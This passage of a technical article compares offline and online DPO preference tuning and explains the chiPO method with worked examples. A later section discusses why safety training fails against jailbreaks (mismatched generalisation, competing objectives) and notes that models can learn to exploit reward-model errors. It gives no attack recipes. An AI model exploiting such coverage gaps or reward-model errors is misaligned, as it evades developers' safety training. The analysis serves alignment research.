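Offline DPO improved every score, but online DPO gained more, especially on chat. In maths, updating the model that generated the responses only every 100 steps gave 58.9 on Math500, about the same as fully online training. The same schedule was unstable on chat.

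The model itself generated the responses for offline DPO, so they matched its behaviour at the start but became less representative as tuning changed it. Distribution shift could therefore explain the online models' advantage, but these models also saw more distinct responses. The chat training ran for up to 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes through its 1,000 prompts, and only the online model had new responses on each pass. This extra data may account for some of its advantage.

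Theory gives a reason to expect an advantage from better coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied a simplified model in which each batch of responses comes from the latest policy. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better and is more informative. Leaving out constants, reaching an error of ε takes

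- C × log(1/ε) comparisons with online DPO
- C / ε² comparisons with any method that samples only from the original policy, in the worst case

where C measures how poorly the policies near the start cover the target. For an error of 0.01, the factors multiplying C are about 4.6 and 10,000. The result assumes that the source of the preferences is just as reliable for new responses as for old ones, which a learned reward model may not be.

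However, coverage doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared offline and online DPO on Pythia language models trained to summarise posts, using the same starting model, optimiser, settings and number of training steps. Offline DPO learned directly from human comparisons. For online DPO, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human comparisons rated them, and the highest- and lowest-rated summaries formed a new pair. Online DPO did clearly better, even though it used no new human judgements.

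The human data had the same gaps in both cases, so offline DPO must have made poorer use of it. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the raters' preferences more easily than a policy can. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the language model were about as good at picking the best summary from a group. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly improved performance, which counts against the idea that online training works simply by providing more examples. The researchers acknowledge that poor coverage probably contributes to the performance gap.

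Online tuning doesn't always outperform offline tuning. *CroCo* (2026), a study of tuning across languages, reports that with the same reward model, offline DPO reached a gain of about 0.6 over its baseline and kept it, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper's explanation is that online training repeatedly rewards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas offline training uses the model's scores only once, to label the data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) likewise argues that responses from other models can be more useful than the model's own at some stages of tuning.

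Online tuning also has limited coverage, because it can only learn from responses that the model produces (*Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2026).

### χPO: a stronger penalty for rare responses

Huang and colleagues argue that offline tuning can be made more reliable without new data. They blame the penalty in DPO, which they consider too weak to stop a model from moving towards responses that the data barely cover. Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), replaces one expression in the DPO loss:

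log(π / π_ref) becomes π / π_ref + log(π / π_ref)

If a response becomes 100 times more likely than under the reference model, the first expression is about 4.6 and the second about 104.6. With χPO, a much smaller change in probability therefore represents the same difference in reward. This is a form of pessimism, because a large increase in the probability of a rare response requires a very large difference in reward.

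One of their examples has four possible responses. Suppose the dataset contains ten comparisons between responses from the reference model. There is about a 12% chance that neither B nor C appears in any of them. The learner knows that one of the two is worth 1 and the other 0, but it has no evidence about which, and it guesses wrong. With β = 0.1, the two methods then lead to these policies:

| | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
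|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reward the learner infers | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 0% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

Both methods start from the same wrong guess, but DPO follows it almost completely and ends up much worse than the reference model. It also lowers the probability of A and D, the only responses in the data. Researchers have seen DPO reduce the probability of both preferred and rejected responses in real language models, and this example shows one way this can happen. A larger β would restrain DPO here, but Huang and colleagues construct other cases in which no value of β works well.

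Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee like the one for pessimistic reinforcement learning. With a suitable β, χPO comes close to any policy that the data cover well. The number of comparisons it needs grows with that policy's coverage ratio. A policy that always gives response A has a ratio of 1 / 0.5 = 2, while one that always gives B has a ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20, so matching the second policy takes about ten times as many comparisons. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn. The proof for χPO assumes that raters' choices follow the formula based on hidden rewards. They show that without this assumption, no offline method can have this kind of guarantee.

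In a small experiment, they tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
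| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The first row uses a standard DPO setup, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage appears when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. The same β keeps χPO closer to the reference model than it keeps DPO, so the lower rows partly compare a strong penalty with a weak one. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is less sensitive to poor settings, but it doesn't show that χPO beats well-tuned DPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to add privacy and robustness.

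### Inputs that safety training did not cover

Prompts, as well as responses, can differ between training and deployment, and an attacker can choose the prompt. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes "mismatched generalisation" as one reason safety training fails. A language model learns from an enormous range of text, then receives safety training on a much narrower range. It may therefore be able to understand and answer some kinds of input without having learned to refuse harmful requests of those kinds.

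They proposed a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train models to be helpful as well as safe, and a request can put these aims in conflict even if it closely resembles the safety examples. An unsafe answer therefore does not show that the input was unfamiliar.

The 2023 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models and changed how they train them. Researchers still use the hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the reasons for these failures are still not well understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new experimental support for it. Neither paper shows how common such failures are in the leading models of late 2026.

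A developer could test whether missing coverage causes the failures by training one copy of the model on extra safety examples of the kind that seems to be missing, and another copy on the same number of familiar examples. If only the first copy stopped failing on new inputs of the missing kind, missing coverage would be the likely cause. If both improved equally, the model may simply have needed more safety training.

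Mismatched generalisation also occurs in online tuning, where the model generates new responses but developers still choose the prompts. When Lanchantin and colleagues tuned a model online using only chat prompts, its Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. The model lost mathematical skill, not safety, but the result shows that online training on one kind of prompt can make a model worse at another.

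Xu and colleagues come closer to testing whether fixed data make a model less safe. They tuned Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, on a public safety dataset and used a separate model to estimate how many of the tuned model's answers were safe.

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 55.4% |
| The same, after first imitating safe responses from the dataset | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe | 95.8% |
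| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own new responses | 99.9% |
| PPO | 99.5% |

Imitating responses from the dataset brought the model closer to the preference data, which Xu and colleagues see as evidence that distribution shift caused some of the failure. But those responses were all safe, so imitating them may also have taught safety directly. The largest gain on fixed data came from removing pairs, without any new responses, so the dataset's contents mattered at least as much as the fact that it was fixed. Removing the pairs in which both responses were safe also made the model much less helpful.

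Developers can train current models with a combination of imitation of written examples, offline preference tuning and online reinforcement learning. If such a model gives an unsafe answer in deployment, developers can't identify the cause from the answer alone. The offline stage may have left a gap in the model's safety training, the model may have learned to exploit an error in the reward model during a later online stage, or no stage may have included that kind of prompt. To isolate the effect of the offline stage, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with and without it, keep the prompts and later training the same, and test every copy on inputs that none of them had seen.
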